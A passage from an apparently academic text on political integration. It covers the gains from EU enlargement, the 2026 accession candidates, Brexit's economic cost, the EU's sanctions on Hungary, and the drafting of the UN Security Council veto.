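The evidence on credibility is good, although it comes from a few countries and depends on judgements about how believable a promise looked at the time. The published version of the paper, Sedelmeier's *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), lists further limits: the model's conditions are very abstract, and the model assumes a generally favourable background without spelling it out.

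### What membership was worth

Candidates accept the rules partly because they expect to become richer. It is difficult to tell whether they do, because nobody can observe the Poland that stayed out. Campos, Coricelli and Luigi Moretti tackled this with a method called synthetic control. For each country that joined between 1973 and 2004, they looked for a weighted mix of countries outside the EU whose income and economic structure matched it closely before entry. The mix then stands in for the country that never joined. If *Y* is the entrant's income per head after joining, and *Yⱼ* is that of outside country *j*, with weight *wⱼ*, the estimated gain is

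*Y* − (*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + …)

where the weights are never negative and add up to one.

A 2019 paper estimated that if the countries it studied had not joined the EU, their incomes would have been about 10% lower on average ten years later. An earlier version, a 2014 working paper, put the figure at 12%. The gains varied a good deal between countries, and the estimate for Greece was negative.

Robert Beyer, Claire Li and Sebastian Weber, economists at the International Monetary Fund, produced a larger figure in 2025. They used regional data to study the 2004 enlargement over a longer period and concluded that it had raised income per head by more than 30% in the new member states and around 10% in the old ones.

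A cautious reader would have some reason to doubt either number on its own. The eastern entrants were recovering from the collapse of communism, and few countries outside the EU went through anything similar, so the match can only be rough. They had also begun to trade with the EU and change their laws well before 2004, so some of the benefit came early and the method may miss it. Still, both studies find a gain, and even the smaller one is large for a change in a country's legal and trading arrangements. The gain also took a decade or more to arrive, which matters for the inequality above because the governments that carried out the reforms had mostly left office by then.

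### Why members let poorer countries in

Existing members have less obvious reasons to admit new ones. Poorer entrants receive money from the common budget and take a share of the votes. In 1985 Greece, a member for barely four years, threatened to block Spain and Portugal from joining until the others agreed to extra funds for Mediterranean regions.

Security has often mattered more than money. Greece, Spain and Portugal were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, and their neighbours wanted the new democracies to last. The Commission advised in 1976 that Greece should wait, but the governments overruled it. Just after the 1999 war in Kosovo, the EU extended its membership talks to six more countries and made Turkey a candidate. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by June both Ukraine and Moldova were candidates. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who chaired Montenegro's talks in October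 2026, called enlargement "a geopolitical necessity", according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro edges closer to EU membership with 21 chapters now agreed* (2026). Rosato's theory that fear drives union explained the European army poorly, but it explains enlargement better, perhaps because a government gives up much less by admitting a frightened neighbour than by handing over its own troops.

Firms in the richer countries also wanted new markets and cheaper places to manufacture. The International Monetary Fund's estimate suggests that the old members gained from the 2004 enlargement, but they still protected themselves. They could keep out workers from the eastern entrants for up to seven years, as Germany and Austria did, and the entrants' farmers started on a quarter of the direct payments that western farmers received. The entrants disliked these terms but signed, as Moravcsik would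 expect of the side that needed the deal more.

Interests alone do not quite explain why countries that expected to lose from the eastern enlargement went along with it. Schimmelfennig argues that their own past statements made it hard to refuse. The 1957 treaty had called on the other peoples of Europe to join, and Western leaders had said throughout the Cold War that the division of the continent was a wrong done to the East. When the eastern countries asked them to honour this, a flat refusal would have been embarrassing. Sedelmeier similarly writes of a "special responsibility" that the EU had taken on. It is hard to know how much shame mattered, since Germany also had strong economic and security reasons to push for enlargement. But it would explain why reluctant governments argued over dates and payments and hardly ever over whether to enlarge at all.

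### How voluntary joining is

No one forced these countries to join. Nine of the ten that entered in 2004 held referendums the year before, and all nine voted Yes, from 54% in Malta to 94% in Slovakia. But in *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that states sometimes choose to join a group they would prefer had never formed. When some states go ahead on their own, they can remove the status quo that the others preferred, and the others then join because being left out would be worse. His main examples are the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Monetary System.

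Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a Europe with no Community at 10, being inside the Community at 8, and being outside it at 6. Once the Community exists, joining is the sensible choice and a majority may well vote for it, even though the country is 2 worse off than if the Community had never existed.

Britain's application in 1961 closely resembles this. Britain had wanted a different kind of Europe, but the six went ahead without it, and it then applied to join on terms it would not have chosen. The eastern countries fit less well, because they had been under Soviet control and few of them wanted to go back to it. But the members did make staying outside less attractive. In the early 1990s they kept restrictions on steel, textiles and farm goods, which were among the eastern countries' most competitive exports.

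Estimates of what membership was worth cannot answer Gruber's question, because they compare entrants with countries that stayed outside an existing EU, and he asks about a world with no EU. Countries that declined to join provide more useful evidence. Norway's voters rejected membership in 1972 and 1994, and Norway is richer than almost every member.

Iceland has now done the same. It applied in 2009, after its banks collapsed, and a new government suspended the talks in 2013. On 29 August 2026 Icelanders voted on whether to resume them, and 52.8% said no, with only the capital voting yes. Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against resuming EU accession talks* (2026) gives the turnout as 82.5%, the highest in any Icelandic vote since 2009. ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026) reports that supporters hoped for lower interest rates and a steadier currency than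 the króna. Some also wanted allies nearby after President Trump's threats to take control of Greenland. Opponents wanted to keep control of fishing, and pointed out that Iceland was already in the single market and the passport-free zone.

Iceland could refuse to join because it had a good alternative. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The drawback, which supports part of Gruber's case, is that Iceland has to apply single-market laws on which it has no vote. Even so, a majority preferred this to membership, and the EU did not punish Iceland for it. Moldova borders a country at war and has a fraction of Iceland's income, so its choice is much less free. The EU did not cause most of that difference, and it would be odd to call its offer coercive just because Moldova's alternative is Russia. Joining seems to be voluntary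 in the ordinary sense for countries that can live comfortably outside the EU, and a choice under pressure for the rest.

### The candidates in December 2026

Ukraine and Moldova formally opened negotiations in June 2024 but made almost no progress for two years, because Hungary would not agree to open any negotiating clusters with Ukraine. Moldova had no dispute with Hungary, but it was delayed too because the EU was handling the two bids together. Hungarians elected a new government under Péter Magyar in 2026, which cleared the way for talks to begin in earnest on 15 June (Jozwiak, *With EU Door Finally Open, Ukraine And Moldova Look To Race*).

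Hungary's demands continued after its change of government. One of its main complaints had been about the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority. On 12 October Ukraine's parliament passed a law on minority education, as Moldova Suverană's *Pas important pentru parcursul european al R. Moldova și Ucrainei* notes, and the next day the EU opened two more clusters. The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026) counted 24 of the 33 chapters open for each country. On 20 November the ambassadors of all 27 members agreed to open the last two clusters, which cover the environment, transport, farming and regional funds. The governments had yet to set a date for the conference that would formally open them.

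Opening chapters is easier than applying the laws they cover, and Ukraine has yet to show that it can apply them during a war and with a long history of corruption. One episode is encouraging. In July 2025 its parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence, crowds protested, the EU warned that money and membership were at risk, and parliament reversed the law within days. The Commission now judges that these bodies work "overall independently and effectively". The protesters may have mattered more than the EU's warning, but they cited the EU's conditions against their own government.

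Montenegro is closest to joining. It has been negotiating since 2012, and on 19 November it closed the chapters on taxation and regional policy, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). That brought the total to 25 of 33 chapters, nine of them closed since July. Its government wants to close the rest by the end of the year, which Byrne called realistic. Officials are already drafting the accession treaty. With about 620,000 people, Montenegro would cost the other members very little, which makes the promise of membership easier to believe. All 27 members must still ratify the treaty, and the French constitution requires a referendum unless three-fifths of parliament votes to waive it.

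Albania has opened all its clusters and met the interim conditions on the rule of law, so it can start closing more chapters. In its November report, the Commission was much less satisfied with the rest. Serbia made no real progress. Turkey's talks have not moved since 2018, and its authorities have stepped up legal action against elected officials and the opposition. The Commission called Georgia "a candidate country in name only". For Georgia to join, its ruling party would have to give its opponents a fair chance of replacing it, and a government in that position may have more to lose than the EU can offer.

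The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) reports that the Commission also proposed to strengthen "gradual integration", in which candidates get some benefits of membership before they join. The most detailed plan for this came in 2021 from two think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade. A candidate would move through stages, receiving half of a member's funding in the first, three-quarters in the second and all of it in the third. In the third stage it would also vote in the Council on matters decided by qualified majority, but it would not yet have a veto.

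In the model's terms, this makes part of the reward closer and more certain, which should help with governments facing elections. But a candidate that already has most of the money and market access has less to gain from the final reforms, and existing members who are comfortable with the halfway stage may never agree to full membership. Candidates have long feared becoming permanent second-class members.

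Staging would not remove the vetoes either. In 2025 António Costa, the president of the European Council, suggested that a qualified majority should be enough to open a cluster, with unanimity kept for the end. Hungary objected, as did several governments that had no quarrel with Ukraine but wanted to keep their own vetoes. Hungarian voters then voted out the government that was blocking Ukraine, but the unanimity rule remained, so Bulgaria can still block North Macedonia.

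## Leaving and disobeying: Brexit and Hungary

Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer offer membership as a reward for following the rules, and it has no power to expel a member. A country that no longer wants to follow the common rules can leave, as Britain did in 2020, or stay and ignore some of them, as Hungary did under Viktor Orbán.

### Article 50 and the two-year clock

The treaties contained nothing about leaving until 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added Article 50. John Kerr, the British diplomat who drafted it, later explained that he had imagined a dictator using it after the EU had suspended his country's vote. It works like this:

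1. A state decides to leave under its own constitution and notifies the European Council. It needs nobody's permission.
2. It negotiates the terms of its departure. At least 72% of the remaining states, with 65% of their population, must approve the agreement, and so must the European Parliament.
3. Membership ends when the agreement takes effect, or two years after the notice if there is no agreement. Only a unanimous decision, with the leaving state's consent, can extend the deadline.

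The deadline for reaching a deal mainly puts pressure on the country that is leaving. Without a deal, Britain would have faced tariffs and new checks on more than two-fifths of its exports, while the other members sold a much smaller share of theirs to Britain.

David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, had promised a referendum if he won the 2015 election. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% voted to leave. His successor, Theresa May, gave notice in March 2017, before her ministers had agreed on the relationship they wanted with the EU. The House of Commons rejected her withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, largely over how to avoid a hard border in Ireland. The other EU governments extended the deadline three times. Boris Johnson replaced her that July and won an election on a revised agreement. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, and the single market and customs union at the end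 of that year.

### Why voters chose to leave

Michael Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who pays for large opinion polls, surveyed more than 12,000 voters on the day of the referendum. Almost half of those who chose Leave said their main reason was that Britain should make its own decisions. Another third named control over immigration and borders, and only 6% mainly expected the economy to do better outside. Remain voters mostly gave economic reasons. These results are close to what Hooghe and Marks would expect when a question about Europe moves from talks between ministers into public politics.

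The argument about sovereignty worked much better in some towns than in others, and polls of this kind do not explain why. The political economists Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that the Leave vote was higher in regions whose industries had faced more competition from Chinese imports, even among people whose own jobs were not at risk. The economist Thiemo Fetzer linked support for leaving to the welfare cuts after 2010, which the British government itself had chosen to make. Immigration was more directly connected to the EU. In 2004, Britain was one of only three existing members that let workers from the new eastern members in freely, and far more came than the government had predicted.

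Economic hardship probably helped determine where voters were receptive to the Leave campaign, but the message that persuaded them was about who governs Britain. The result is harder to explain with Moravcsik's theory, in which producers shape what a government wants. Britain left even though, in a business survey answered mostly by finance directors, only 24% had held a positive view of Brexit at the time of the vote.

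### What leaving cost

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) also used some of that survey's data in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, the fullest estimate of the economic damage. They used two methods. They first compared growth in British income per head since the referendum with growth in 33 other countries, weighted in five ways. By early 2025, Britain had fallen behind by 6% to 10%, and by 8% on average.

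The estimate depends a good deal on the weight given to each comparison country. Giving more weight to large, nearby economies produces the 6%, but these countries also lost trade with Britain, so the comparison may understate the damage. A synthetic control, the method that Campos and his colleagues used to estimate the gains from joining, produces one of the highest figures. But 61% of the imaginary Britain in that calculation is the United States, whose economy grew unusually fast for reasons that had little to do with Europe.

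The second method compares British firms with one another:

*Yᵢₜ* = *β*(*Eᵢ* × *Postₜ*) + *fᵢ* + *mₜ* + *eᵢₜ*

Here *Yᵢₜ* is an outcome for firm *i* in year *t*, such as growth in its investment. *Eᵢ* measures the firm's ties to the EU before the vote on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging measures such as its exports to the EU and the EU share of its staff. *Postₜ* is 0 before the referendum and 1 after it. *fᵢ* accounts for lasting differences between firms, *mₜ* accounts for shocks that hit every firm in the same year, and *eᵢₜ* is what remains unexplained. If *β* is negative, firms with close ties to the EU slowed more than the others. The researchers applied this to about 7,000 firms and adjusted for how badly the pandemic had hit each one. The method misses harm to firms with no direct ties to the EU, so it tends to give smaller loss estimates.

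Combining the two, they estimate that Brexit had made the economy 6% to 8% smaller by 2025. A revision, which Axios' *The cost of Brexit, 10 years later* (2026) dates to June 2026, kept that range but narrowed the estimated loss of investment from 12–18% to 12–13%. Forecasters in 2016 had expected a long-run loss of about 4%. That was roughly right for the first five years, but the loss kept growing.

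Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes a 4% loss of productivity from Brexit. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, accepts that there was some harm but considers the higher estimate almost entirely wrong. Brexit's effects are hard to separate from those of the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock, as the Kent Clark Center's *Brexit* acknowledges, though it points out that even 4% is a large loss. The 8% figure is easier to doubt than the 6%, because the highest comparisons depend heavily on American growth.

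Britain kept tariff-free trade with the EU, yet it seems to have lost nearly as much as the roughly 10% that Campos and his colleagues think entrants gained. Common rules may therefore be worth more than the absence of tariffs. The Centre for European Reform's *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (2026) supports this, attributing most of the lost trade to leaving the single market rather than the customs union. It also estimates that Brexit had reduced the number of EU-born employees by about 785,000 by 2024. Voters who had wanted less immigration still did not get it, because new visa rules brought in so many people from elsewhere that the foreign-born workforce grew.

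### Britain and the others since

No other member has followed Britain. Between 2016–17 and 2020–22, the share of people who told the European Social Survey they would vote to leave the EU fell in every member state it covered. In Finland it dropped from 29% to 15%. Marine Le Pen's party in France and Matteo Salvini's in Italy stopped campaigning to leave the euro. Britain's difficulties probably put people off leaving, although the pandemic and the war in Ukraine also gave them reasons to value the EU.

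British opinion has changed too. UK in Changing Europe's *Ten years on* (2026) reports that support for rejoining averaged 60% in that year's polls. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, says of Brexit that "we have lost more than we gained", according to ABC News' *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship* (2026). He has not ruled out rejoining, but describes it as far off.

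On 20 November 2026, Britain and the EU announced agreements on food standards, carbon trading and a scheme for young people to live and work abroad. Xinhua's *EU, Britain agree on food trade, youth mobility* (2026) reports that most food shipments should no longer need health checks from March 2028, and that the British government expects the three agreements to add as much as 0.5% to national income by 2040. None will take effect until both sides have ratified all three.

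Under the first two, Britain will change its rules whenever the EU changes the corresponding ones, an arrangement called dynamic alignment. Fella (2026) explains in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* that British officials can comment while the EU drafts its rules but will have no vote on them. If a dispute goes to arbitration and raises a question of EU law, the Court of Justice will interpret that law. Almost half of Leave voters had wanted above all for Britain to make its own decisions, but in these fields it will have less say than it had as a member. The Conservatives and Reform UK, the party led by the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage, have promised to scrap the agreements.

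### Hungary and Article 7

Orbán never tried to take Hungary out of the EU, which sent it billions of euros a year. His party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. One early law cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and removed many of the most senior ones. The Commission had no specific EU law on judicial independence to enforce, so it sued Hungary for age discrimination at work. It won in November 2012, but by then other people held the posts, and few of the judges got them back.

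Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union is meant to deal with attacks on democracy and the rule of law. Four-fifths of the governments can declare that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. A qualified majority can suspend a country's rights, such as its vote in the Council, but only after all the other governments agree that the breach is serious and persistent.

The Commission began this procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The Polish and Hungarian governments promised to protect each other, which made it impossible to get the required unanimous vote of every government except the accused. The other governments held hearings for years without voting even on the first step. The procedure might have worked against a single offending government with no allies.

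### Withholding money

In 2020 the EU adopted a budget conditionality rule that did not require unanimity. Poland and Hungary tried to stop it by holding up the EU's seven-year budget, and gave way only when the Commission agreed not to use the rule until the Court had decided on its legality. The Court upheld it in February 2022.

| Tool | What it covers | Who decides | What a state can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
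| Court action | Breach of a particular EU law | Court of Justice | Money, usually if it ignores a first judgment |
| Article 7 | Serious and persistent breach of values such as democracy | Every other government, then a qualified majority | Its vote and other rights |
| Budget rule | Rule-of-law failings that threaten EU money | A qualified majority of governments | EU funds |

The budget rule is easier to use but much narrower, because it covers only conduct that puts EU money at risk. Rigging public contracts does this, but bullying newspapers may not.

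In December 2022 the Council froze 55% of the money for three Hungarian regional programmes, about €6.3 billion. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion. Governments settled on the lower figure as part of a wider deal in which Hungary lifted its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. Hungary could not veto the freeze, but it could bargain with its vetoes over other decisions.

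The Commission also withheld money under separate conditions attached to the funds. At the end of 2022, Hungary could not draw on most of its €22 billion in regional funding and €5.8 billion in pandemic recovery grants. Hungary then strengthened the independence of its judicial council, and the Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023. It did so the day before a summit at which the other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection between the release and the summit, and the European Parliament sued it for releasing the money.

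Orbán made limited concessions but kept control of the state, much as Mečiar had in Slovakia. Hungarian voters removed him in April 2026. Péter Magyar's government made recovering the frozen funds a priority and tightened the rules on public contracts, conflicts of interest and prosecutions, as Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) describes. On 13 October the Council ended the funding curbs it had imposed in 2022, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). About €2 billion of the original sum had already expired.

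The Commission was still reviewing more than €10 billion in recovery money that month. Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who had just visited Budapest, wrote in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) that the new laws largely met the conditions but that their effect in practice remained to be seen.

The freeze lasted more than three years without making Orbán give up much. It may have helped Magyar by letting him promise voters that a change of government would release the money, but Hungarians were also tired of corruption and a stagnant economy. The freeze's effect on the new government is clearer, because Magyar had a list of reforms to pass and stood to gain a large sum by passing them quickly.

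Poland's case was similar. The Commission withheld recovery money, and from late 2021 the Court fined Poland €1 million a day over its disciplinary system for judges. The Law and Justice government made some concessions but left most of its changes in place until it lost the 2023 election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of Donald Tusk's reform plan. Most of the necessary laws had not yet passed, and presidents allied with Law and Justice later blocked some of them. Hungary had to pass its laws first, which seems safer.

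### Why market law held better

Some eastern members seriously violated liberal-democratic norms after joining, but as a group they complied well with ordinary EU law. Sedelmeier found that in their first four years of membership, virtually all of them complied better than virtually all the older members.

The available sanctions explain much of this difference. If Hungary keeps out a lawful French product, the exporter can sue in a Hungarian court, and the Commission can bring its own case. Nobody can sue in the same way for a fair election campaign. Another reason is that candidate countries had spent years training officials to apply market law, and many local firms profited from it. A ruling party gains no such profit from an independent judiciary and may lose power because of it. A party that captures the courts also weakens the bodies that would otherwise enforce EU law against it.

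### What a right to leave does

A parliament can accept majority voting more easily if it knows that a later parliament can undo the decision. The right to leave therefore makes joining safer, but it can't have been essential, since every member except Croatia joined before Article 50 existed. A member's departure can also help those who stay. Britain would probably have resisted the joint borrowing of 2020 if it had still been a member.

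Britain's departure did not stop the EU from working, because a market of 27 countries is still worth having. By contrast, the coal and steel treaty's guarantee to France about German heavy industry would have been worth little if West Germany could have left on two years' notice, and the treaty had no exit clause.

The possibility of leaving can do harm even if nobody leaves. In 2015 Greeks who feared that their country might drop the euro took their savings out of the banks, so the government had to close the banks and limit withdrawals. A member can also bargain by threatening to leave. Cameron did this before the referendum and won limits on benefits for EU workers, which would have applied if Britain had stayed.

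One compromise is to allow exit but charge for it. Fella notes that under the new food agreement, a side that withdraws within ten years must pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks, unless it leaves because of a serious and continuing breach by the other. The charge may deter a future British government from withdrawing, and would at least compensate the EU if one withdrew anyway. Compensation would be a poor remedy if a departing member could do irreversible harm before it paid.

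## The founding of the United Nations and the great-power veto

The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations to keep the peace. Members could leave on two years' notice, the same period Britain later had under Article 50 of the EU treaty. The United States never joined, Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933, and Italy did so in 1937. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland (League of Nations, 1939), which left Britain and France as the only great powers still in it.

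Vetoes also hampered the League, because almost every decision there needed the agreement of every state present. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. Japan could vote down the Council's resolution against its 1931 invasion of Manchuria. The planners of a successor wanted far fewer vetoes, but they also wanted the strongest states to join and stay, so they left the veto with only a few states.

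### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

From August to October 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats drafted a plan at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. Under the plan, an assembly of all members would discuss issues and make recommendations. A Security Council of eleven members, five of them permanent, would make decisions about war and peace that every member of the organization had to carry out. France would get the fifth permanent seat "in due course".

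The four governments all wanted the permanent members to have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute in which it was involved. In September, President Roosevelt met the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, to persuade him that it should not. Stettinius writes in *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State* that Roosevelt told Gromyko that American husbands and wives in trouble may state their case but never vote on it. Stalin (1944), in *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, answered that the four powers must be unanimous on all questions, including those about themselves, and complained of "absurd prejudices" against his country.

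Stalin had reason to be stubborn, because the Soviet Union would sit on a Council full of America's friends and had already been expelled from the League of Nations. Abstaining was less risky for the United States, which could usually count on enough votes to protect itself. Even so, by January 1945 Roosevelt was worried that the Council might settle a quarrel with Mexico without an American vote.

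Roosevelt also had to consider the Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League and would have to approve the new treaty by a two-thirds majority. Harry Truman, who succeeded him in April, later wrote that the Senate would not have approved any arrangement without a veto. Britain wanted to protect its empire. It also wanted France on the Council, as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and a fellow colonial power, while the United States pressed for China.

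At Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed a compromise that Roosevelt had proposed in December. A permanent member involved in a dispute would abstain when the Council was considering whether to recommend a peaceful settlement, but could veto sanctions or force. The minutes taken by Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat, record Churchill's example that China could ask for Hong Kong back and be heard, but Britain could veto any action to force its return (Bohlen, 1945, *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*).

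Stalin doubted that China would be satisfied with expressing an opinion. He also recalled the Soviet Union's expulsion from the League of Nations in 1939, and Churchill replied that the British and French had been very angry at the time. Both Churchill and Edward Stettinius, by then the American secretary of state, assured Stalin that the organisation's power could not be directed against a permanent member. The next day, 7 February, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula. He then asked for separate seats for two or three Soviet republics (Bohlen, 1945, *Bohlen Collection*), and Ukraine and Belarus eventually got them.

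James describes the veto as having "multiple parentage", which fits these documents better than blaming Stalin, as people often do, or calling it mainly an American invention, as others have. The Soviet government fought for the widest veto, but the American government needed one too.

### The smaller states at San Francisco

Fifty countries met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945 to turn the plan into a treaty, the UN Charter. Many of them objected that a veto for five states contradicted the equality the great powers had promised. On 22 May they asked the sponsors 23 questions about how the veto would work. France had considered leading these countries and had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat. It changed its mind once it saw that others would have a veto anyway, partly because a veto could keep the Council out of French colonies.

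The sponsors' reply, reprinted in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, is the fullest defence of the veto from the time. The sponsors pointed out that the great powers had each had a veto in the League's Council, so the right was not new, and that the five could not act alone, because a decision needed seven votes out of eleven. They also argued that the great powers could not be expected to send their forces to war over a decision they had opposed.

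The sponsors had more trouble explaining why the veto should also cover peaceful settlement. They argued that even an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the start. This made some sense, but it meant that a single great power with no part in a quarrel between two small countries could stop the Council from proposing terms to them. The sponsors added that if anyone disputed whether a question was procedural, and therefore exempt from the veto, the decision on that dispute would also be subject to the veto.

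The Soviet side went further at the start of June and claimed a veto over discussion itself. Truman had sent Harry Hopkins, a former Roosevelt aide whom Stalin trusted, to Moscow to talk about Poland. Hopkins raised the veto dispute with Stalin on 6 June, and Stalin called it insignificant and gave way. Stettinius believed the conference would have failed otherwise.

Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the campaign to narrow the veto. He accepted a veto on the use of force, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but found no satisfactory argument for a veto on conciliation. His amendment would have let any seven members of the Council decide on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

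It lost. Evatt (1945) reported the vote minutes later in *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable sent at 1.15 a.m. on 13 June. Of the 50 delegations, he wrote, 10 were in favour, 20 were against, 15 abstained and 5 were absent. He called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval" because Belgium, Canada, India and other abstainers had earlier supported his position.

The amendment, however, needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so with 20 votes against, it needed 40 in favour. There were only 30 other delegations, so it would have failed even if all of them had voted with Australia. Evatt would have had to win over some of its opponents.

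He had predicted that most countries would yield "under great pressure". Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the others and told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto and torn up the Charter. But a report in the National Library of New Zealand's collection of a 1946 debate shows that some Latin American governments resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure. They may simply have preferred a UN with a veto to no UN.

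The committee then approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2 (Colombia and Cuba), with 15 abstentions. Connally had also remarked that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". In terms of Nash's bargaining model, the great powers got most of what they wanted because they had a tolerable fallback and the small powers had hardly any.

Smaller states did better on other subjects. They won the General Assembly the right to discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and gave economic and social work more prominence. Australia proposed 38 substantive amendments, and Evatt counted 26 that the conference either adopted in some form or made unnecessary through other changes (*Evatt to Makin*, 1945). His count is probably generous.

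### The Charter's main articles

Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The Dumbarton Oaks draft had referred to matters that were "solely" domestic under international law. The sponsors replaced this with the vaguer wording, and Belgium, Peru and Uruguay regretted the loss of a legal test. The ban does not apply when the Security Council takes enforcement measures against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council itself decides what counts as a threat.

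Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 27 contains the voting formula agreed at Yalta. Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen members, ten of them elected for two years, and a decision needs nine votes. Any of the five permanent members can block a decision by voting against it, unless the matter is procedural. An abstention does not count as a veto, although the text requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", which could easily be read to mean that all five must vote for the decision.

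These rules give the Security Council supranational power over 188 of the UN's 193 members. In September 2001, after the attacks on the United States, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. The fifteen governments on the Council bound 174 others that had no vote on the resolution. In this respect the Security Council has more power than the EU's Council, where every government has a vote on the laws that bind it.

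The Council is intergovernmental in relation to its five permanent members, because each of them can veto any new obligation. They can't always escape an existing one, however, because lifting sanctions takes another decision that any of them can veto. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, but the sanctions themselves, which Russia had voted for, remained in force.

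Under Article 43, members were supposed to sign agreements promising forces that the Council could call on. The five powers' chiefs of staff would advise it on how to use them. The five could not agree on the size or location of these forces, and by 1948 the talks had stalled. No country has ever signed such an agreement. The Council can authorise a war, as it did against Iraq in 1990, but it has to rely on willing governments to fight it.

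Articles 108 and 109 protect the arrangement from change. Two-thirds of the Assembly must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it. Australia wanted ratification by three of the five to be enough, according to a survey by its Department of External Affairs (1945). Article 109 allows for a conference to review the whole Charter, but any changes it proposed would need the same ratifications. In 1946 Cuba asked for such a conference to abolish the veto. According to the Australian Delegation, United Nations, Gromyko opposed any amendment and described unanimity among the five as the backbone of the UN. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a review, but it has never held one.

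The Charter has no clause on leaving. The drafters did not want to encourage departures, but they declared that the UN would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to leave. Indonesia, the only state that has tried to leave, withdrew in 1965 and returned the next year.

### How the UN grew

The UN began with 51 members: the fifty countries that attended the San Francisco conference, plus Poland. Growth was slow at first because the Soviet Union vetoed applicants friendly to the West and the Western powers denied Soviet allies the votes they needed. In 1955 the two sides agreed to admit sixteen countries together.

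| Year | Members |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 |
| 1955 | 76 |
| 1970 | 127 |
| 1990 | 159 |
| 2000 | 189 |
| 2011 | 193 |

Much of the UN's later growth came from the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. A new state gained recognition and a vote in the General Assembly by joining, and it did not have to adopt anything like the EU's acquis. The great powers lost little by letting it in because their vetoes remained as strong as before, whereas in the EU every new member reduces the voting weight of the others.

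The UN also took on work its founders had not planned, most visibly peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, Britain and France vetoed the Council's attempts to respond. The General Assembly then met under a procedure the United States had promoted in 1950 for such deadlocks, and sent about 6,000 lightly armed soldiers to separate the two sides. Countries volunteered the soldiers, who could stay only as long as Egypt agreed. Egypt told them to leave in May 1967, and war broke out within weeks.

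The UN has since run more than seventy peacekeeping operations. This looks like the spillover Haas described, but the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for operations they considered illegal, even after the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that members could be charged for them. Under the Charter, a member two years behind with its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost no votes in its 1964–65 session, and the United States then stopped insisting on the penalty.

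The Security Council's use of sanctions grew mainly after the Cold War. Before 1990 it had imposed binding ones only twice, on white-ruled Rhodesia and South Africa. It then imposed them on many states and armed groups, and began to freeze the assets of named individuals. These freezes brought it into conflict with the EU's Court of Justice. In 2008 the Court annulled the EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's terrorism list, because he had no fair chance to contest the listing. Germany's constitutional court had put similar pressure on the EU's Court over basic rights in 1974. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review complaints from people on the UN's list.

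The permanent members have occasionally agreed in advance to limit their own vetoes. In 2015 the Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. The sanctions would return if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, but none could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China rejected the result as unlawful, and the mechanism could not make them apply sanctions they opposed.

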